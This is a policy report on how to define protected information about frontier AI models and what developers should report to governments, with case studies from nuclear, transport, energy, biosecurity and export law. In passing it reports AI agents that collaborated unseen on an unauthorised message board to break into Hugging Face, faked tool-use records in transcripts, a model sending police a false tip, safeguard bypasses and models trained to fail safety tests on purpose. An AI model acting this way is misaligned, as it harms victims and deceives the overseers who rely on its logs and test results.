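# Security-critical information about frontier AI systems: how to define it, document it and report it to governments

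## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and why they do not know it

Security-critical information about frontier AI means non-public facts about the most capable AI models, their developers and their use. A fact qualifies if a government needs it to prevent or respond to severe harm, or if its leak could enable such harm. A handful of companies hold nearly all of this information. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have tried to obtain it through executive order, statute and voluntary agreement. As of December 2026, the United States still has no general federal law that requires developers to give it to the government.

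A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a web browser, so nobody can infer its dangers from its intended use. Because capability is hard to measure and harder to write into a statute, laws usually rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. These laws concern large-scale harm. The Illinois General Assembly, for example, defined *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain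 kinds.

Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Filters and monitoring are part of a model's *safeguards*, the measures against misuse, theft and behaviour the developer did not intend.

### What only the developer can see

Developer X, a hypothetical company, trained its Model A with 3 × 10^26 operations. It keeps the weights closed, so customers query the model over the internet and never hold a copy.

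Long before Model A existed, Developer X knew how much compute it would use, what data it would be trained on and what it was for. An outsider could perhaps have guessed from chip purchases that a large training run was coming, but not what it would involve. The security protecting the model's weights is just as hard for outsiders to inspect. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the only trace may be an entry in Developer X's access logs.

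*Capability evaluations* test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers publish some results and have a good deal of freedom to choose which. The US government gets a partial view of its own through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS.

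Developers often use a model inside the company before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. This *internal use* increasingly includes having AI systems write code, run experiments and help to build the next model. Representative George Whitesides introduced a bill in August 2026 to have the government track this. He said the government was "essentially flying blind" on how fast developers were handing this work to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The bill would let federal evaluators ask developers for estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review, but taking part in the evaluations would stay voluntary.

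Incidents show the gap most plainly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, later reviewed the episode. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports their finding that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face could see an intrusion from its end but could not see the message board. The reviewers also found faked records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, so a developer's own logs need checking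 too.

Developers sometimes learn of incidents late. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Known cases are poor evidence of how common such incidents are, because outsiders cannot count the ones that a company missed or did not disclose. Ten members of the House made a similar complaint in September, writing that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

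### Why it stays inside the company

US federal law mostly covers AI events that also fall into another regulated category. For example, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident that it judges material to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. CNA concluded in a September 2026 explainer that a developer that finds an alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if no data leaks and no investor or consumer loses anything.

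In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Within days, three federal agencies published practices, which Hoefer describes as voluntary, for handling incidents during training and testing. The task force's demand carries less weight than a statute with penalties, and it covers only incidents, not training plans or the state of a company's security.

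Developers also have reasons to put little in writing. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

Governments are partly to blame. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government, and notes that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, but AI regulators had no comparable access. The paper also warns that building the expertise to understand developers' reports would take significant time and talent.

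### Facts a government must receive and facts that must not leak

The definition at the start covers two kinds of security-critical information: *reportable information*, which a developer must or should give to a government, and *protected information*, whose disclosure the rules restrict because a leak could cause harm.

Information that a government needs for defence can also help attackers. In an invented example, an evaluation shows Model A finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that runs water-treatment plants. The government needs to know quickly, so that it can warn the plants and press for a repair before someone else's model can do the same. But an extortionist who obtained the evaluation file could learn from it which software is weak and how to use a model to attack it.

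The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report within seven days a capability that could materially enable serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would exempt the report from release under freedom-of-information law. Such a capability is plausible. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and CSIS connects the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities with the White House's brief interest in reviewing models before release.

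Other facts are either dangerous to leak or useful to governments, but not both. The weights of Model A need the strictest protection, but a written report has no reason to contain them, because the government only needs to know how Developer X guards them. A government may well want to know the planned date of the next training run, and a leak of that date would help competitors far more than attackers. Companies will still want to keep the date secret for commercial reasons, so a reporting standard has to distinguish commercial secrecy from secrecy that prevents harm.

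Much of the literature uses the term "safety-critical information" rather than "security-critical information". Kolt and colleagues divide it into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. They don't draw precise boundaries between the categories, and they acknowledge that a method for making a model behave as intended could count as a fact about its development or as a mitigation. Engineers have long called a system safety-critical when its failure can injure people. The term "security-critical" avoids confusion with that usage and reminds readers that leaks of this information are dangerous.

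### What reporting is for

Kolt and colleagues identify three goals for reporting. The first is awareness of risk, so that developers and officials learn how models fail and where safeguards fall short. The second is better industry practice. A company can revise its precautions after reading about a danger a competitor found, and a duty to report evaluation results might deter it from neglecting safety to develop models faster. The third is regulatory visibility, which gives policymakers enough information to set sensible rules and act on the dangers governments are best placed to handle. For example, if a report describes a new biological or cyber capability, national security specialists can propose further tests.

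These goals call for different readers. For visibility, only government needs to read a company's reports, but better practice requires other developers to read at least part of them, and each extra reader could leak a dangerous detail. To limit this risk, Kolt and colleagues propose that details of development go only to government, while facts about risks and mitigations also go to independent experts and to developers who contribute reports of their own. It is unclear how well this would work, because their case rests largely on comparison with aviation, healthcare and finance, where reporting habits are much older.

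### Documentation, sharing, reporting and response

People often use "reporting" loosely for several different activities. A hypothetical week at Developer X illustrates the differences. On Monday, an engineer adds new test results to the company's file on Model A, which is documentation. On Tuesday, the company warns other developers about a prompt that gets past its safeguards, which is information sharing. On Wednesday night, someone uses stolen credentials to copy the model's weights. The security team disables the credentials, which is incident response, and the company notifies the legally designated authority, which is incident reporting.

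The last three come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose information-sharing scheme includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the paper's comparison, information sharing is continuous, goes in many directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts with an event that meets set criteria, goes one way, from company to authority, and is usually compulsory. Incident response happens in real time, mostly inside the company, and aims to contain the damage and recover from it.

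Mixing up information sharing, mandatory reporting and the ability to act on reports causes problems. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if a remark there can trigger a legal duty to report. And a government can receive reports without having staff who can act on them.

The Forum also wants narrow triggers for compulsory reports, and would leave most *near misses* (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) to voluntary channels. This preference is unsurprising, since its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, but the worry that too many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to notice is reasonable. The AI Incident Reporting bill, by contrast, would require developers to report near misses where only luck prevented serious harm.

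The Forum's comparison leaves out documentation, although the other activities draw on it. Kolt and colleagues list existing forms of documentation, including data sheets, model cards and system cards, and suggest building on them. A *model record*, the structured file on one model that a developer keeps, updates and submits, would build on these forms. The comparison also leaves out routine compulsory filings. Illinois, for example, will require the largest developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use, quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule. Such a filing is continuous like sharing and compulsory like incident reporting, but no incident triggers it.

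### The main instruments in December 2026

The first US attempt at compulsory federal reporting was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training activities, who held the weights and the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. Its successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release.

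The states have gone further. California's law is already in effect, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but many of its duties do not begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Congress has passed neither the FRONTIER bill nor the AI Incident Reporting bill. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER bill and may go ahead without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to a 19 November summary, the bill would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting bill was referred to committee in June and has not had a vote,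 according to LegiScan's bill tracker (*AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if this Congress ends in early January without passing them.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025; its reporting rule never went beyond a proposal |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force; voluntary access to models before release |
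| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act's duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025; the Code is a voluntary way to meet them |
| FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) | In House committee since July 2026; revision under way |
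| AI Incident Reporting bill (H.R. 9477) | In House committee since June 2026 |

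## Drafting the definition: how other security laws define sensitive information

Before emailing an evaluation file to a contractor, an engineer at the fictional company Developer X needs to know whether the law protects it. Defining protected information as "information whose leak could cause harm" is too broad to answer this, because almost any technical document could help somebody do harm. Regulators of nuclear power, transport, energy, pathogen research and exports have all needed narrower definitions. Some of these have worked for decades, while others have failed publicly.

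### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress wrote the broadest definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines *Restricted Data* as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Information that fits this definition is restricted even if no one has shown that it is dangerous or marked it secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the usual reading, a new bomb design that a physicist works out at home is Restricted Data as soon as it exists.

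This approach made some sense when Congress first took it in the 1940s. Very few people could judge which facts about fission were dangerous, and if the law had protected only the facts they had already judged, a discovery might have spread before it was covered. People drafting AI laws have a similar problem, so some will be tempted to cover "all data concerning the training of frontier models".

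The *Progressive* case of 1979 is the best reason not to adopt a definition that covers information even when it comes from public sources. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from published material and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of where Morland had found it. In March a federal judge blocked publication. It then emerged that the government had left reports with sensitive weapons details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November.

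No appeals court ruled on whether the US constitution allows the government to treat a citizen's own deductions as its secret, but the definition clearly failed in practice. It had no exception for facts that a determined amateur could assemble in a library, and by suing, the government signalled to everyone that Morland had got much right.

In 1980, Congress adopted a narrower category, *Safeguards Information*, for the security of civilian nuclear plants. It covers a licensee's detailed measures for protecting nuclear material and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the items in Part 73 of its regulations, including security plans and the layout of alarm systems. The Commission can extend the list, but only to information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress also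 told the Commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed, and gave it no power to withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments.

Frontier developers are in much the same position as those licensees. They are private companies that create unclassified information in the ordinary course of business and have to guard it. The exception for waste shipments is also worth copying, because it exempts in advance a fact that officials might want to keep secret and that people living along the route would want to know.

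### A harm test joined to a list

*49 CFR 1520*, a regulation of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), defines *Sensitive Security Information* (SSI) with both a general test and a list of sixteen categories. Under the test, information from security work is SSI if the agency has determined that disclosing it would invade privacy, reveal trade secrets or other confidential business information, or be detrimental to the security of transportation. The categories include security plans, vulnerability assessments, threat information, training materials, the specifications of weapon detectors, and airport screeners' tests and scores. The sixteenth covers any other information that officials determine to be SSI.

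The word "or" weakens the general test, because a trade secret qualifies even if its leak would endanger nobody. One label therefore covers both information kept secret for commercial reasons and information kept secret to prevent harm. The list weakens the test further. A record in a listed category counts as SSI unless the agency provides otherwise in writing, so no official has to ask whether that particular record is dangerous. The question comes up mainly when someone wants the record released and an official must find in writing that it no longer meets the test.

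In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA had no guidance beyond the regulation on what qualified as SSI or who could decide, and did not regularly check its staff's decisions. Staff of the House oversight committee concluded in 2014 that TSA officials had released some SSI against the advice of the agency's own SSI office, and had used the label to keep other information from the public. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security objected when TSA blacked out parts of an audit of computer security at Kennedy Airport, even though similar details had already appeared in public reports.

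TSA also applied the definition to a man who could not have been sure it covered what he disclosed. In 2003 an air marshal, Robert MacLean, told a reporter that TSA was cancelling overnight missions during a hijacking alert. He had learned this from a text message that was not marked as SSI. TSA fired him in 2006 and only afterwards issued a formal order stating that the message had been SSI. MacLean won in the Supreme Court in 2015 because whistleblower law protects such disclosures unless a statute prohibits them, and TSA's prohibition was in a regulation. Staff at AI developers may well want to warn the public about something, so anyone drafting a definition for those companies should expect the same argument.

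The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) defined sensitive information more carefully. In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) restricted access to details of energy infrastructure. The later version, FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), keeps a definition whose conditions must all be met. The information must be specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure. It must also give details of how energy is produced or moved, be potentially useful to a person planning an attack, already be exempt from release under freedom-of-information law, and do more than give the infrastructure's general location.

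Applied to AI, that last condition would exclude the fact that Developer X has a data centre in Ohio, which any local newspaper can report, but not the floor plan showing which room holds the weights of Model A.

FERC also requires a company that wants secrecy to explain how each portion qualifies, propose how long protection should last, separate the sensitive parts where feasible and file a public version with those parts blacked out. If the company gives no justification, FERC can refuse protection and release the document. But FERC keeps the material non-public as soon as the company makes the claim, and may not rule on the claim until somebody asks for the document, so an exaggerated claim can go unexamined for years. A designation lasts up to five years, but secrecy can also continue after it expires, because FERC still treats the document as non-public until an official decides to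 lift the restriction.

### Combinations of agent and effect

Sensitive information is harder to define in biology, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. US policy from 2012 defined *dual-use research of concern* as life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. To make this definition workable, officials listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven kinds of effect, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Reviewers considered an experiment only if it involved a listed agent or toxin and could be expected to produce a listed effect, and they then judged it against the general definition. The policy triggered oversight and did not make anything secret, but secrecy rules can also combine a general definition with specific lists.

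The policy's weakness is its list of agents, because a virus that nobody has listed can become dangerous during an experiment. The White House widened the list in a new policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace that policy. The order defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" differently. It keeps a list of seven outcomes and requires that the work could have significant societal consequences, but it drops the list of agents and covers any infectious agent or toxin with the potential to cause disease. Laboratories lose a quick way to rule themselves out, but the definition still applies when someone works on a new organism.

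For AI, a list of model names or a compute threshold would correspond to the agent list, and a description of what the information lets a reader do would correspond to the effects. A definition based on effects is likely to stay useful for longer, because a method for getting a model to write attack code is dangerous whether the model took 10^26 or 10^25 operations to train.

### Export control and model weights

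Export law mostly leaves people free to discuss technical matters at home but requires a licence to send certain knowledge abroad. By statute, *technology* means information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, so whether a document counts as controlled technology depends on the item it helps to develop, produce or use. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For many controls, the regulations limit "required" to the information peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance, which leaves out general engineering knowledge. They also generally exclude published information.

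Model weights fit this scheme badly because they are closer to a finished product than to knowledge of how to make one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this by adding a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would have covered Model A, which is closed and was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. An engineer could apply this test quickly, without judging whether the model was dangerous.

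On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The weights control remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule, mainly about chips and foreign data centres, formally removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

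In between, the government decided to restrict two models and used a different tool. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer the "Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

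The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated worry was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Anthropic disputed the technical basis in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

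On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, for Mythos only, and on 30 June he withdrew the requirement altogether. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for future releases and to inform it of malicious activity, according to the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic's duty to report malicious activity thus came from a negotiation that lasted less than three weeks.

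The letter's legality is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over emerging technologies and on a regulation about military-intelligence users. The statutory definition of technology seems to require that the models be "necessary" for some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify one. Customers also sent the models questions over the internet without ever receiving a copy, and three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, argue that lawmakers designed these rules for "discrete transfers of static information", whereas a model produces new answers on demand.

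The legal distinction between sending something and giving access to it may be changing. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule on chips departs from that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The June letter worked within hours as an emergency measure, but it didn't work as a definition, because it named two products and gave no property that other developers could check their own models against. The government doesn't publish such letters, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry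 them, they could instead publish those features in a temporary category that the export rules already provide.

The episode also mixed protecting information with controlling access to a service, which a drafter should keep apart. A definition of protected information can cover the description of how to get past Fable's safeguards, which deserved protection if the method was as serious as officials feared. Customers' access to Fable belongs in rules about releasing and exporting models.

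### Too many labels

Agencies wrote most of these definitions, and many others, separately. In 2006 the GAO counted 56 designations for sensitive but unclassified information at 26 agencies. Staff often could not tell what another agency's designation required of them. In 2010 President Obama ordered a single system, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (CUI), which keeps the older categories but gives them common markings.

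The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for SSI still gives two definitions after the merger. The Department of Transportation's covers disclosures detrimental to transportation safety, and TSA's covers those detrimental to the security of transportation.

A new AI label should therefore be its own CUI category, with one definition. But CUI alone would not be enough. A category must be based on a law, regulation or government-wide policy, and the system covers only information that agencies hold or that others create or hold for them. It doesn't cover the files Developer X keeps for its own purposes, which contain nearly all the sensitive material.

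### Choosing among the options

| Definition | What brings a fact in | When protection starts | When it ends | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Subject | At creation | When the government removes it | Potentially everyone |
| Safeguards Information | Listed items; additions need a harm finding | At creation | When it no longer meets the criteria | Licensees and others who hold it |
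| Sensitive Security Information | Harm test and open list | At creation, for listed items | When officials find in writing that it no longer qualifies | Operators, contractors, funded researchers, officials |
| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information | Type of detail and usefulness to an attacker | When a company claims it or an official designates it | Nominally after five years | Officials and recipients who sign an agreement |
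| Dual-use research of concern (2012 policy) | Listed agent and listed effect | Triggers review, not secrecy | Not applicable | Research institutions with US government funding |
| Export-controlled technology | Link to a controlled item | Once the item is on a control list | On publication or removal of the control | Anyone who exports it |

A definition based only on subject matter is easy to apply, but information that falls under it is nearly impossible to exempt. A definition based only on potential harm is fairer in principle, but junior engineers would have to predict what an attacker could do with a file, and if they face penalties for guessing wrong, they will mark everything as sensitive. FERC's approach, which requires information to be both of a listed type and useful to an attacker, suits AI best. Staff can use the list to identify which files to consider, then use the harm test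 to exclude most of them.

Officials need some way to add to the list. Someone drafting it in early 2024 could easily have left out software flaws that a model discovers by itself, yet by the spring of 2026 such flaws were a reason for Anthropic to hold a model back. But TSA's catch-all shows the risk of letting officials add anything indefinitely. Having additions expire unless someone justifies keeping them would limit that risk and preserve most of the flexibility.

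There is a strong practical reason to protect files from the moment they are created, because developers produce sensitive files every day and these could be stolen before an official designates them. MacLean's case is a reason not to punish people on the same basis. A statute can protect a file from the start but make penalties depend on whether it was marked or on what the person actually knew.

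Expiry dates matter more for information about AI than for information about the power grid, because a substation may stand unchanged for forty years, while a trick for getting past a model's filters loses most of its value once the developer fixes the filters or retires the model. After years of complaints about SSI, Congress used the 2007 Homeland Security appropriations act to require the department to release SSI more than three years old on request, unless it was still part of a current security plan or the secretary gave a written reason for withholding it. This rule puts the burden of justification on whoever wants continued secrecy, which FERC's five-year limit does not fully do.

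The *Progressive* case is a reason not to impose a duty on outsiders who work the information out for themselves. A duty limited to people who receive it through their job or under an agreement is much easier to defend in court. Nationality is a poor dividing line, at least for day-to-day handling, because many of the people who build and secure these models are foreign nationals.

### An illustrative clause

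The following illustrative text does not come from any law or bill. In it, "catastrophic harm" means mass casualties or more than 1 billion dollars in damage from a single incident.

> **Protected information (illustration)**
>
> 1. *Protected information* means non-public information about a frontier model or its developer that falls into a category in paragraph 2 and would, if disclosed, materially help someone to steal model weights, defeat a model's safeguards or cause catastrophic harm.
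>
> 2. The categories are:
>    (a) the weights of a frontier model;
>    (b) specific details of how a developer guards those weights, including unrepaired weaknesses;
>    (c) a working method of getting past a model's safeguards;
>    (d) the questions, answers and transcripts of a capability evaluation;
>    (e) an unrepaired software flaw that a model has found;
>    (f) any category that the authority adds by published notice, with reasons. An addition lapses after one year unless the authority renews it in the same way.
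>
> 3. Information is not protected if it is lawfully public, or if its disclosure would harm only the commercial position or reputation of a company or agency. The existence of a model, an evaluation or an incident is not protected information.
>
> 4. Protection starts when the information comes into existence. Anyone who sends it outside the developer must mark it. A person who discloses unmarked information is liable only if that person knew it met paragraph 1.
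>
> 5. Protection ends after three years unless the authority extends it in writing. Weights remain protected as long as the developer keeps them closed.
>
> 6. This clause binds developers, their staff and contractors, officials, and anyone who accepts protected information under an agreement. It does not bind a person who works out the same information independently.

The definition gives sensible results in easy cases. The transcript in which Model A finds the water-treatment flaw falls under 2(d) and 2(e) and meets the harm test, so the engineer must mark it before emailing it to the contractor. The planned date of Developer X's next training run isn't on any list, so the security label doesn't apply. No definition can provide legal protection for reports once a government has them.

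### Three hard cases

**The weights of an open model.** Suppose another invented company, Developer Y, has published the weights of its frontier model for anyone to download. Paragraph 3 excludes these weights because they are lawfully public, and a legal label could not recall the copies already downloaded. BIS similarly left open-weight models out of its 2025 rule.

The trouble comes the day before publication. At that point the weights are non-public, listed in 2(a) and quite possibly helpful to someone planning catastrophic harm, and paragraph 6 binds the developer. Read literally, the clause forbids Developer Y to release its own model. Lawmakers may want such a ban, but they should debate it openly and not create it by accident in a definition. The clause needs another sentence: *a developer may publish the weights of its own model unless another law forbids it.*

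Weights that a thief posts online, by contrast, keep their protected status because they were not lawfully made public. Developer X's staff and government officials still may not pass copies around, although the clause does not cover outsiders who download them. This is awkward, but letting a thief end a file's legal protection by uploading it seems worse.

Some information about an open model may need protection for longer than the same information about a closed one. If an evaluator finds a way to get working attack code out of Developer Y's model, nobody can fix the copies people already have. The finding falls under 2(c), and the authority would have good reason to extend protection beyond three years.

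A university group might publish a paper on a technique that cuts the compute needed to train a highly capable model by a factor of ten. This could matter more for security than most stolen files, because it would let many more people build dangerous models. The clause doesn't cover it, because the paper is public and training methods are not on the list.

A drafter could try to catch such papers before publication. In 2012 Dutch officials required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent a journal his paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. He got the licence and the paper appeared. The episode showed that a government can intervene before publication, though this gives officials control over what a scientist may send to a journal. Doing the same for machine learning would mean screening an enormous number of papers, nearly all of them harmless, and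 the *Progressive* case suggests how a US court case over one of them might go.

Developer X's own refinements to the published method are a harder case. They are not public, and a leak might save a hostile government months of work. The authority could add a category under 2(f) and, borrowing from export law, limit it to the details peculiarly responsible for the gain in efficiency. Without a limit like this, developers could label all their research a security matter. A permanent entry for training methods seems premature while nobody can say which methods would qualify. A government can still ask developers to report important new methods, because reporting requirements can cover information that is not protected.

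**Dangerous test questions.** Specialists in biological weapons write 500 questions, with model answers, to find out whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen. Category 2(d) seems made for them, yet the clause fails at its opening words. Questions about growing a virus are information about biology, not "about a frontier model or its developer". Paragraph 1 should read *about a frontier model, its developer or an evaluation of such a model.*

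The harm test has a gap as well. The answers could help an attacker and meet it easily. Many of the questions would not, taken alone, but their leak does another kind of damage: if they end up in a model's training data, the model may score well by having memorised the answers, or a developer could train it to fail on exactly those questions and appear safe. TSA anticipated something like this when it protected descriptions of the test objects used to check weapon detectors. Paragraph 1 therefore needs a further harm: *or make a capability evaluation unreliable.*

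The answer to each question may also be somewhere in the open literature, which raises the same problem as Morland's new arrangement of public facts. Here the clause can reasonably protect the collection, because it binds only people who work for a developer or the government, or who received the set under an agreement. A biologist who writes similar questions from textbooks can still publish them. A government that pays for a test set should settle the set's confidentiality in the contract, before anyone writes the questions.

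TSA also protects screeners' test scores, but an AI rule should probably not protect every test result. Model A's overall result shows the public how dangerous the model is without showing anyone how to misuse it. A breakdown of which topics get past the safeguards is more useful to an attacker. As drafted, 2(d) doesn't mention results. Adding *and results detailed enough to show where safeguards fail* would cover the breakdown without restricting the overall result.

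## Choosing which facts about a model to report

Developer X, the invented company, holds thousands of documents about Model A, most of which would be no use to a government. A drafter can't use the definition of protected information to find the useful ones, because some protected information, such as the weights, is dangerous to leak but useless in a report. The drafter has to start by asking what officials would do differently if they knew a fact.

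### Three questions to ask about a fact

A drafter can put each candidate fact through the same test:

1. Which government decision would the fact change?
2. What harm follows if the developer withholds it?
3. What harm follows if it leaks?

A good description of a decision also names the office that makes it. CAISI chooses which models to test and in what order. The Commerce Department chooses whether to restrict exports, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency chooses whether to warn water utilities about a flaw in their software. A fact matters to one of these decisions only if it could change what the office does. If CAISI will test Model A on biology regardless of the developer's own score, the score doesn't affect the decision to test, although a breakdown by topic could help the testers decide where to start.

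The standard has to set the questions before anyone knows the answers, so developers should report reassuring results as well as alarming ones. If they reported only alarming results, an official who received nothing about a model could not tell whether it was harmless or nobody had tested it.

The harm from withholding a fact depends partly on whether officials can find it out for themselves. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, weighed eight kinds of fact that a company knows before it trains a model, including the planned dates, the compute, the data and the site. Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt data centre only really makes economic sense for frontier training, and outsiders can often see its power supply in satellite data. So officials could find the site without a report, though more slowly. But nobody outside Developer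 X can find out that Model A has discovered the flaw in the water-treatment software.

Some facts are useful mainly for checking others. Belfield notes that a training run's length, compute, dataset size and expected model capability should be roughly in proportion. If Developer X forecast modest capabilities from a very large training run, an official would have good reason to ask why.

Leaks can help a thief or an attacker, or they can merely embarrass the company or cost it money. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds another danger. If rivals learn that a developer has moved much of its computing power to internal research, they may speed up their own.

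When a fact is both useful and dangerous to disclose, the drafter can often replace it with a less detailed one. Suppose officials want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Model A. A floor plan, a list of everyone with access and a summary of the most recent external break-in test would all help answer that. The summary is enough for most decisions and would help an attacker least. The standard should ask for the least detailed version of a fact that would still change the decision. If even that version is too dangerous to send, an inspector can read it at the company's offices.

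Each fact is then made public, reported only to governments or left unreported. Developers should still keep the unreported facts on file, because officials can't foresee every decision they will face.

### What the existing lists contain

The Commerce Department's list comes from a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), which took its topics from Executive Order 14110. Developers would have reported their current and planned training and how they secured it, who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They would also have reported any other information relevant to safety, reliability or national security. Owners of large computing clusters would have reported the clusters' locations and computing power.

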